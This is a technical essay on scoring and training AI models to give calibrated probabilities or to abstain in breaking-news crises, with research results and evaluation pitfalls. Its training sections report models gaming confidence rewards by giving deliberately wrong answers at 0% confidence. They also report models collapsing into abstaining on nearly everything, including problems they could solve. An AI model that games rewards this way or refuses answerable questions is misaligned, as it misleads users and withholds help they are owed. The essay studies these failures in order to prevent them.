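Neither formula can score "I can't tell yet", because that answer contains no number. If abstaining carried no penalty, an assistant could get a perfect average by never giving a probability, so the evaluator has to penalize abstaining.

Suppose the penalty for abstaining is 0.16 under the Brier score. An assistant that believes an event has probability p, and honestly reports it, expects a penalty of p(1 − p), so it should abstain when p(1 − p) is more than 0.16. Since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, that means abstaining when p is between 20% and 80%. Lowering the penalty for abstaining to 0.09 would widen this range to between 10% and 90%. Raising it to 0.25 or more would eliminate the range, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

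The penalty for abstaining doesn't encourage an assistant to overstate its confidence just so that it can answer. An assistant that is 70% confident in an answer expects to lose 0.16 by abstaining, 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.2725 by stating 95%.

But the charge suppresses answers that the assistant should give. Suppose a dam above a town normally has a 1% chance of failing during a storm. Tonight, engineers have measured leaks that justify a probability of 50%. An honest assistant that reports 50% has an expected loss of 0.25, which is 0.09 more than if it abstains. In an ordinary storm it would report 1%, at an expected loss of 0.0099. The residents would therefore get an estimate when it told them nothing new, but not on the night when they should consider leaving.

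But p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is. It doesn't depend on what the residents already believe or how much evidence the assistant has, so the engineers' 50% has the same expected loss as a 50% from someone who has no idea.

### Charging by what the user would otherwise believe

When the assistant abstains, the residents act on their fallback belief, b. The evaluator can set a better penalty by scoring the abstention as if the assistant had stated b. For residents who know only how the dam usually behaves, b is 1%.

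By the same algebra as before, the expected loss from abstaining is (b − p)² + p(1 − p). Stating p honestly costs p(1 − p). The part that reflects how unpredictable the event is appears in both and cancels out, so speaking improves the expected score by

(p − b)²

For the dam, that is 0.49², or about 0.24, so the engineers' 50% is now one of the most valuable answers the assistant could give. An assistant with no evidence should believe the same 1% as everyone else, and it gains nothing by repeating it. This applies Levinstein's point that scoring rules can measure the value of information, since an answer is valued by how much it improves on the belief the user would have had without it.

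An honest assistant would still never expect to lose points by giving a number, even if it only moved someone from 30% to 31%. Deducting a small amount from the score whenever the assistant gives a number would account for the user's time and attention. With a deduction of 0.01, the assistant should give a number only if its estimate is more than 10 percentage points from the fallback belief.

Under this scheme, an assistant whose estimate is less accurate than the user's own will score worse than if it had said nothing. If the true chance of a power cut was 20%, telling the florist 5% adds 0.0225 to the expected score, where lower is better. Leaving her with her own estimate of 15% adds 0.0025.

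For rare dangers, the logarithmic version of the repair works better. Under the Brier score, raising someone's estimate from 1% to 8% is worth 0.0049, the same as raising it from 50% to 57% and less than the fee. Under the logarithmic score, the first change is worth about 0.099 and the second about 0.010. The larger value for the first change suits the pharmacist's case, because she should move her stock at any probability above 2%. Few people would change their plans between 50% and 57%.

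The hard part is finding b. A base rate is the easiest choice and works when people have heard nothing, but it fails when a rumour is spreading. Suppose the evidence about the harbour bridge justifies 10%, which is also the base rate, but people who have read the rumour believe 40%. With b set to the base rate, the answer "about 10%" has no value, so the fee makes the assistant abstain. But the same answer is worth 0.3², or 0.09, if b is the 40% people believe, because it would calm them.

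An evaluator could instead have a sample of people read the abstention and then ask them how likely the event is. The abstention should come first because it can change what people believe, as the notice that an AI was deferring apparently did to some clinicians. The survey would also distinguish a bare refusal from an abstention that reports the evidence. If a refusal leaves people at 40% and a report that nobody has confirmed the strike lowers that to 15%, the report's excess loss is 0.0025 and the refusal's is 0.09. Such surveys cost money and can't cover every question, so most evaluators will have to use base rates and occasionally check them against a survey.

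### Every score assumes a set of users

Choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores amounts to making a claim about who will use the answers. The cost-loss model describes one such user, who protects against an event when its probability is above c, the ratio of the cost of protection to the possible loss. Measured as a share of that loss, failing to protect when the event happens costs 1 − c more than necessary, and protecting when it doesn't happen wastes c.

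Levinstein's example is a woman who takes an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 40%. Her loss is 0.6 if she gets caught without it and 0.4 if she carries it for nothing. A score that counted only her losses would never penalize a forecaster for being honest, but it would also leave much exaggeration unpenalized, since she takes the umbrella whether the forecast is 41% or 99%.

The statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that averaging these one-person scores over people with different thresholds always gives a proper score. Nearly every proper score is such an average, and they differ in how much weight they give each threshold. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes the average as a portfolio of yes-or-no decisions that the forecaster may have to support without knowing which will come up.

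Spread the thresholds evenly from 0 to 1 and suppose the assistant states q. If the event happens, everyone whose threshold is above q is unprotected. Their losses, averaged over all users, are

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)² / 2

If it doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold is below q has wasted the cost of protecting:

∫ from 0 to q of c dc = q² / 2

These are exactly half the Brier score. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state the result without the factor of one half, but this doesn't affect comparisons between assistants.

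When an assistant believes an event is 70% likely but says 95%, people who take precautions only above some probability between the two will take them when they shouldn't. The Brier score counts their losses, but accuracy doesn't, because it considers only a user whose threshold is 50%. Much AI research implicitly evaluates predictions for that user. Flores and colleagues had a language model sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by how they evaluated yes-or-no predictions. More than half the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy, and few used a proper score.

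The logarithmic score gives a threshold c the weight 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is about 101 at a threshold of 1% and 4 at 50%. It therefore gives most weight to the thresholds of people who should act on a small chance or who need near certainty. In Levinstein's example of a house fire, chances of 1% and 0.01% justify very different spending on insurance, and the logarithmic score reflects that. But it also treats chances of one in a million and one in ten million as importantly different, even though no homeowner would act differently.

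Each penalty stated in an open rubric sets one confidence threshold for answering. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, then average a rescaled version of the open-rubric score over every threshold. If all thresholds are weighted equally, the result is 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. An evaluator who uses this average doesn't have to choose between penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

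The extra point for a right answer matters when the model chooses its own answer, as with "Which city was hit?" Under the Brier score alone, a model could name a city it knew was wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and prove that scores averaged over thresholds in this way don't encourage it. With the extra point, a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, while an honest guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average. The problem doesn't arise when scoring the probability that a missile hit the bridge, because the question fixes the event.

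### Choosing the weights for a crisis

Most of the thresholds Richardson collected from several trades lay between 1% and 20%. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally, so most of its weight goes to thresholds that few people may have. Some medical statisticians have objected to the score for this reason, because doctors deciding on a biopsy would consider only a narrow range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

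This is an improvement for questions about danger, but it fails to penalize some exaggeration. If the range stops at 20%, an assistant that believes 31% gets the same score for saying 99%, because everyone whose threshold falls in the range would take precautions at either number. Such a score would not discourage exaggeration that could mislead the military unit preparing to board a ship, which needed near certainty. It is safer to put most of the weight between 1% and 20% and a little everywhere else, which keeps the score strictly proper.

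No choice of weights covers every case. Levinstein's version of the argument assumes that a person's belief doesn't affect the event, which is false for a bank run. The average also counts only losses to people deciding what to do about the event, so it would give credit for a well-calibrated "30% likely to be Michael Mallinson" and leave out the harm to him. Evaluators should keep questions like these out of the average and score them on whether the assistant withheld the name or the number and reported what the authorities had said.

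## Training a model to give a probability or abstain

A developer can use a score to train a model as well as to grade it, usually through reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes several answers, perhaps eight, and a grader gives each one a reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. After many thousands of answers, the model mostly responds in the ways that received the highest rewards.

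Most training of this kind gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. To fix this, some researchers have the model state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches its accuracy. Others let the model abstain and penalise wrong answers.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

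r − (q − r)²

where r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. At 70% confidence, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one loses 0.49, while a wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states that chance honestly, it earns p² on average. The reward therefore favours both finding better answers and being honest about them.

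The logarithmic score would not work in place of the Brier score here. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score works if it is bounded and the bonus is large enough.

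In July 2026 Tan and colleagues tested what happens when a developer gets this wrong. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. These are the shares of right answers:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
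| Correctness and double the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

Doubling the Brier term makes a deliberately wrong answer worthwhile whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic term, the threshold is about 65%. The problem was therefore worst on hard questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user could easily mistake for honest doubt.

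A developer who wants the logarithmic score's heavy penalty for false certainty can still use it with two changes. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they reduced the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its normal weight, and they suggest keeping stated confidence away from exactly 0% and 100%.

### What RLCR gained and what it cost

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question depends on two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. Length is in tokens, the word fragments a model writes.

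| Model | Right answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR, without written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The main drawback is longer output, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Skipping the analysis cuts the text by more than half and keeps most of the benefit. Asking the ordinary model to write the same analysis, without the new reward, only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

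The result on other datasets is more worrying for crisis questions. An error of 0.21 means the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average when the subject changed. Its confidence in competing answers also added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets, the same fault that appeared in the forecasts of strikes and diplomacy before the Iran war.

The probabilities can also be coarse. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained their own RLCR model, which gave confidences only in steps of ten percentage points. The pharmacist who should move her stock at any chance above 2% needs finer steps.

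### Rewarding abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each, using eight H100 graphics processors. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
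| Right 1, anything else −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| TruthRL, with −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| TruthRL, with 0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

TruthRL halved the wrong answers compared with the two-value reward and lowered the share of right answers by less than four points. It abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer.

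In theory, a penalty of 1 gives a model no incentive to abstain on a yes-or-no question. The trained model still abstained on 14.6% of questions that offered two candidate answers, perhaps because it had learned to abstain on harder questions. A developer shouldn't rely on this behavior and should set a higher penalty for crises.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty for wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On competition-style maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model got 11.4% wrong with no penalty, 6.25% with a penalty of 1 and 2.75% with a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 1, it still got 87.6% right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on about a third of the problems, including many it could have solved.

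The team also chained the models, passing each problem to a less cautious model whenever a more cautious one abstained. The full chain got 90% right and 10% wrong. This can work for maths because another attempt may find the solution. If nobody yet knows whether the bridge is standing, a less cautious model can only guess.

### One model for every threshold

Training and maintaining a separate model for each penalty is expensive, so researchers have tried putting the penalty in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the abstention rate of a single model trained this way varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues produced almost no change.

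He and colleagues traced the earlier failure to a routine step in GRPO, the training algorithm that most of these studies use. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half abstain. A wrong answer loses 1 if the target is 50% and 9 if it is 90%. After the division, both penalties become −1, so the model gets the same training signal at either target.

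The RLEC method leaves out the division. This makes the large penalties at high targets unstable, so RLEC gradually shrinks all the rewards at those targets during training. Scaling a right answer's reward and a wrong answer's penalty by the same factor doesn't change when abstaining is the better choice.

The team trained two Qwen models on 30,000 maths and HotpotQA questions, going through them five times. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was about nine points below the highest target.

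The 30-billion-parameter model did better, falling short of its targets by an average of 0.1 percentage points across all the test questions, compared with 2.5 for RLCR. But on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, its average shortfall was 37 points, and always abstaining would have scored better. The model was much better at judging whether it had solved a maths problem than whether it knew an obscure fact, and breaking news contains many facts that no model could know from training.

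RLEC suits questions such as "Which city was hit?", where the user can set one confidence target for any answer. It suits yes-or-no questions about danger less well, because a single target can't require 95% certainty for "no" and only 75% for "yes". If the model is trained to give the probability of the event, the developer can apply both thresholds in code.

### How training collapses into always abstaining

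Suppose a model gets a hard kind of question right once in 50 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering earns 0.02 on average, so the model soon learns to abstain. Once all eight responses sampled for a question are abstentions, they get the same reward, and the training program has no better response to reinforce. The model then stops improving on these questions, even if more practice would have taught it to answer them.

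Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that the training signal fades as a model settles on any one kind of response. They demonstrated this with a small network that could either reach a distant goal in a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With a reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the network stopped going there under one standard algorithm, and with 0.3 or more it always went there.

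Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) ln P(right) + c ln(1 − P(wrong))

Here c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. On a logarithmic scale, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Rare right answers therefore get a large weight and can make the model less likely to abstain. This works only if the model occasionally produces a right answer, so the developer needs to sample enough answers to each question.

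On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the abstentions replaced wrong answers.

Other faults in the set-up can cause the same collapse:

- An excessive penalty can make answering seem hopeless. The logic-puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.
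- A poor grader can reject correct answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right.
- Training on examples of "I don't know" can spread refusal to other subjects. A model that imitated such examples on factual questions went on to abstain on 91% of school maths problems, most of which it had solved before.

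A training run can recover from a spike in abstentions. With a penalty of 10, the logic-puzzle model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles after 80 training steps but on only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on most hard ones. A developer should track abstentions on easy and hard questions separately, because the overall rate doesn't show whether a model is abstaining mainly on hard questions or on nearly all of them.

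### Training against a simple filter

Before retraining an assistant, a developer should check whether filtering its answers would work as well. In October, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* For the simpler filter, they asked the original model whether its answer was true, corrected the resulting probability using 500 past questions, and displayed the answer only if the probability was above a threshold. A more elaborate filter, the selector, was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to recognise correct ones. For the retraining approach, they trained the answering model itself with reinforcement learning.

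They scored a right answer at 1 minus the threshold, a wrong one at minus the threshold and an abstention at 0, then averaged the results for thresholds of 65% and 85%:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: answers wrong | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
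| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the simple filter and got fewer of them wrong. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total on one machine, compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

This doesn't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning, because each run used only 504 questions, far fewer than the successful studies used, and results varied a lot between runs. But a developer with a small budget would do well to start with a selector, which doesn't change the assistant's other abilities.

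Reusing a selector on new questions is risky, even when they resemble the ones it was fitted to. Terven and colleagues fitted their selector and its probabilities to TriviaQA, then applied them to NQ-Open without refitting. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, yet every method they tried scored lower on NQ-Open than always abstaining. Questions about the first hours of a war differ from trivia much more than the two datasets differ from each other.

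### What trivia leaves out

Trivia questions have fixed answers that somebody already knows, so a model can justifiably become more certain as it learns more. During a crisis, the best estimate at 15:00 may be "about 30%", regardless of what inspectors find the next day. Training on trivia teaches a model to judge what it knows, but gives it little practice in judging what anyone could know at the time.

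The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs most closely resemble a news blackout, and CRAG's web pages contain some irrelevant or mistaken material. Neither dataset reproduces a case where five sites copy one official, a bulletin predates the strike, or a network deliberately publishes the same false story.

Some training methods could make these problems worse. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have a model write ten answers and reward it for saying "sure" when at least half agree with the one it gave. They add a separate reward for accuracy because the answers can agree and still be wrong. On a crisis question, ten answers that all rely on the same wire story will agree, so the agreement reward would teach the model to say "sure" even if the story is false, which only the later outcome can show.

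### Learning from forecasts that came true or didn't

Turtel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on forecasting questions, rewarding it according to what happened. They also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which He and colleagues explain as a way to preserve the effect of large forecasting errors.

Suppose, for example, that an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model gives two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast is better by 0.32. On average, the 70% forecast is better by 0.04, as it should be. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so only how often each forecast wins matters. The 90% forecast wins seven times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

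Bereket and Leskovec (2025) later also found that removing the division reduced overconfidence. This overconfidence does less harm in trivia, where a well-informed model can be nearly certain, than in a crisis, where the evidence often justifies a probability of 30% or 70%.

A model trained on forecasting questions could still handle breaking news badly. If the answer to most of those questions was no, the model could learn to favor that answer and make the same mistake as ChatGPT, which falsely denied that Maduro had been captured.

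### A recipe for crisis questions

None of these studies trained a model on replayed crises, so the following recipe is a proposal based on their results.

The first step is to collect rumours and questions from past crises without regard to how they turned out. A model trained only on a list of famous attacks, or only on a list of debunked claims, would learn to treat every alarm as real or every alarm as false. Combining the two lists isn't enough, because the model may learn to recognise which list a question came from. False rumours are also harder to find afterwards, since people delete posts and newspapers seldom report that nothing happened.

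The proportion of true rumours in the training set also matters. If one in ten is true in reality but half are true in the training set, the model will learn a base rate of 50%. A wire story with a likelihood ratio of 4 should then raise its estimate to 80%, when the correct figure is 31%. The developer can keep the real proportion, or use equal numbers of true and false rumours and count each false one nine times as heavily as a true one.

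Next, the developer should recreate the news as it stood at each hour and give the model a search tool that returns only those pages. If the developer hands over the pages instead, the model gets no practice in deciding to search, which is where many assistants fail. Later edits to old pages can reveal the outcome, as can training data from after the crisis. Forty crises with 24 hourly versions each make 960 exercises, but only 40 independent outcomes if every exercise for a crisis asks about the same event. The developer should therefore weight each crisis equally and avoid splitting its hourly versions between the training and test sets.

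True stories probably attract more coverage than false ones, so a model trained on real archives may learn to judge a claim by how many pages repeat it. A propaganda network could exploit that by publishing many pages. To prevent this, the developer can add copies and planted pages at random to both true and false cases, so that the number of pages doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. But if a program writes all the planted pages in the same style, the model may learn to recognize the style instead of tracing the source.

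The model then gives a probability, and training rewards it according to the later outcome, using the Brier score or a capped logarithmic score without the division by the standard deviation. It is safer to leave abstention out until the model has learned to estimate, because otherwise it may learn to abstain every time. A single outcome is a noisy signal. If the bridge was hit, the reward will favour a model that counted one story five times and gave 99% over one that sensibly gave 31%. Only a large and varied set of crises can correct this. Questions that nobody can ever settle give no reward, and leaving them out removes some of the murkiest cases from training.

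Once the probabilities are sound, the developer can train the model to abstain. The penalty for abstaining should depend on what people would believe after reading the reply, so that a bare refusal is penalised more than a report of the evidence. Asking people about every training answer would be too slow, so the developer will probably need a grader that checks whether an abstention includes the relevant facts and times from the search results. If the grader doesn't check relevance carefully, the model can reduce its penalty by padding refusals with irrelevant facts. If the penalty is too high, the model may invent a number instead of abstaining. When Wei and colleagues penalised all abstentions, wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 26.9%.

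The training set should also include settled questions, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election, and reward plain answers to them. Otherwise, a model that learns caution from rumours may also become cautious about established facts. Questions about unnamed suspects need a separate rule, because a reward based on outcomes would favour a lucky guess at a killer's name. The grader should penalise any name the authorities hadn't released when the question was asked, even if it later proved correct.

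## Checking the behaviour before and after release

A model that did well on replayed crises in training may still fail inside a product with its own system prompt, search tool and filters. To test for this before release, an evaluator writes questions with dates and criteria, freezes the news as it stood at each hour, and asks both the product and the bare model. The evaluator then records the kind of answer each gives, settles the questions and scores the answers. Mistakes at most of these steps make the assistant look better than it is.

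### Writing the questions

Test questions, like the questions an assistant gives estimates for, need a definite event, a deadline with a time zone and a rule for what counts as the event happening.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents for much of this work. Some agents drafted questions from news articles and company reports and added criteria. Others rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could settle it. The team kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts and estimates that about 4% of those had no valid answer, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus.

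It's best to write the questions during the crisis, before anyone knows the outcomes. Questions written from old articles are biased towards things that happened and often contain details nobody would have asked about beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on one block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset. An evaluator can run a similar check by asking a model the questions without giving it any news. If it easily beats the base rate, either the wording reveals the answers or the model remembers them.

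The test set should include both questions that could be answered from the evidence available at the time and questions that nobody could answer yet. Otherwise, an assistant that always abstains or never abstains could appear to have good judgment.

### Freezing the news

A search engine's date filter is quick to use, but it doesn't reliably recreate an old news day because it lets through later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 393 old forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the chosen date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

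The later information got in through several kinds of page. A missile database first published in 2017 was updated with new launches until 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch from December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. The hardest case to filter was a timeline of US–Iran conflict from 1951 to 2025, because it revealed the answer to "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?" only by not mentioning a war.

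Leaks like these can make a poor forecaster look excellent. On 93 questions, a model that saw only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than always answering 50%. With the leaking pages, it scored 0.108. El Lahib and colleagues picked questions where at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

Murphy added three defences to the date filter: a language model that screens the results for later information, data tools that stop at the chosen date, and a block on websites that would settle the question. The order of the search results can still reveal later information. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

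Saving the pages during the crisis avoids most of this. Li and colleagues gave their models the news available at 11 points in the Iran war, but a test of breaking news needs a copy at least every hour, because news sites overwrite their stories. The evaluator can then let the assistant search the saved pages with simple word matching, which isn't influenced by what became important later.

Bosse and colleagues used a method that needs fewer resources. They saved one set of research notes in October 2025 and later gave the same notes to Gemini 3 Pro, which did not exist when they did the research. This compares forecasting ability fairly but doesn't test how well a model searches.

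### What the model already remembers

Frozen pages don't help if the model learned the outcome in training. Telling it to ignore anything it learned after a certain date fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably judge which date a piece of their knowledge belongs to. It is safest to use only crises that began after the model's release, but there are very few of these, so evaluators often use older ones and then look for signs that the model remembers the outcome.

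The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which evaluators usually take as a sign of leakage. They did better because a model's knowledge of the world becomes more outdated the further events are from its cutoff.

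Comparing the model with an older one can separate the two explanations. For example, a new model might average a Brier score of 0.10 on crises from before its training cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, while an older model, whose training ended before any of these crises, scores 0.17 and 0.19. The older model did worse by 0.02 on the later set, so about that much of the new model's 0.08 gap probably has nothing to do with memory. The other 0.06 is the estimated effect of remembering outcomes, and without it the new model would score about 0.16 on the earlier crises. This method assumes that, memory aside, the passing of time affects both models' performance equally. If the older model is too weak to benefit from fresh knowledge, the estimate will be too high.

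Even a faint memory of the outcome can spoil a test of an assistant's forecasts. Suppose an event happened, and the assistant would have given it a 30% chance without any memory of it. The Brier score for that forecast, where lower is better, is 0.49. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to about 0.12. That is three-quarters of the improvement the assistant would get by remembering the outcome fully and forecasting 100%.

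### Asking the product and recording its answers

Developers can replace live search in their product with the saved pages and leave everything else as it will be for users, including the system prompt and any filter that might flag a question as fraud. They have to set the date to the hour being tested and remove any notice added to the prompt after that. They can also give the bare model the same question and pages to help locate a fault. If the model's answer reports the capture of a president and the product's answer denies it, retraining the model is probably the wrong fix.

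Outside testers can't replace a product's search tool, so they have to ask their questions live. All testers should ask each question in several new conversations, because a single run may not show that the assistant's search decisions are erratic.

For every reply, the evaluator should record the time, the model version, the pages it opened and the kind of answer: yes or no, a probability, an abstention with a report, or a bare refusal. "Probably not" fits none of these and needs its own label. The method used to sort replies can change the count a lot. Moon had a language model judge whether each reply was an abstention, and compared this with a rule that looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence. For one of the models tested, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 1%. People should label a sample by hand before trusting either number.

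### "Not yet" is not "no"

On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, traders on Polymarket put the chance of a strike by 28 February at 20%, by the end of March at 63% and by the end of December at 75%. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses this case to show that such prices combine two judgements, whether an event will happen and when. Dividing 20% by 75% gives about 27%, the traders' implied chance that a strike would come within the week if one came by the end of the year.

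An evaluator who asks "Will the US strike Iran?" without a deadline can't score the answer fairly, because the score depends on when the question is marked. If an assistant says 75% and the evaluator marks the question "no" on 27 February, the Brier score is 0.56. If the evaluator marks it "yes" a day later, the same forecast scores 0.06. Asking about several deadlines gives each probability its own outcome, and the evaluator should score each one only after its deadline has passed.

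Scoring early also skews the set of questions. A question about whether something will happen by Friday can settle early only as "yes", so anyone who collects the settled questions on Wednesday gets only yeses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found this fault in published tests. In one, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a model that knew they had already settled.

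Questions about past events need two times, when the event happened and when it was first reported. If a missile hit the bridge at 14:30 and the first report came at 15:05, an assistant that answered "no" at 14:50 wrongly denied the strike, even though no page could have corrected it. "I can't find any report of a strike yet" would have been a good answer then. To find first reports, Fan and colleagues had an AI agent search twice, independently, and used a third search to resolve conflicting answers. They dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market, and kept 208 of 256.

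A high share of correct answers can also hide missed events. Polymarket has advertised that, a month before a market settles, its prices are on the right side of 50% about nine times in ten. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets settle "no", so low prices are usually right. All 208 conflict events did happen, yet Fan and colleagues found that prices pointed to only 56% of them a day before the news broke. An evaluator should therefore report the share of real events the assistant missed alongside its overall accuracy.

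### When people dispute the outcome

The raid that captured Maduro settled two Polymarket questions in opposite ways. Accrue's *US forces in Venezuela by...?*, a copy of the market's listing, shows a "yes" on whether US military personnel would physically enter Venezuela by 31 January. Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* shows a "no" on whether the United States would invade by the same date.

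The invasion contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket said after the raid that a mission to seize one man did not qualify, even though Trump had said the United States would "run" the country. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on the question, and Quartz quoted one who accused the company of redefining words at will. Polymarket's reading of its own rule seems defensible, but the word "invade" in the contract's title has a broader meaning than the rule.

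An assistant that answered "yes" to "Did the US invade Venezuela?" on 3 January would have been right or wrong depending on whose definition of "invade" the evaluator used. An evaluator would do better to ask separately whether US troops had entered the country and whether they were holding territory. The evaluator must also settle the definition before seeing any answers, because clarifying it later can favour one assistant, even by accident.

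Another Polymarket question was whether Iran had struck Israel on 10 March 2026. Intercepted missiles did not count, even if they landed or did damage. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, had reported that a missile hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh that day. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people who had bet on "no" demanded that he change the report to say that only fragments had fallen. He did not change it, although someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree, and others threatened his life.

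An evaluator running a small private test won't face that kind of pressure, but may well use the same articles to settle questions. A single news story that can be edited later shouldn't decide an outcome. Saving copies of the articles and checking a second source with its own access to the facts make tampering easier to spot.

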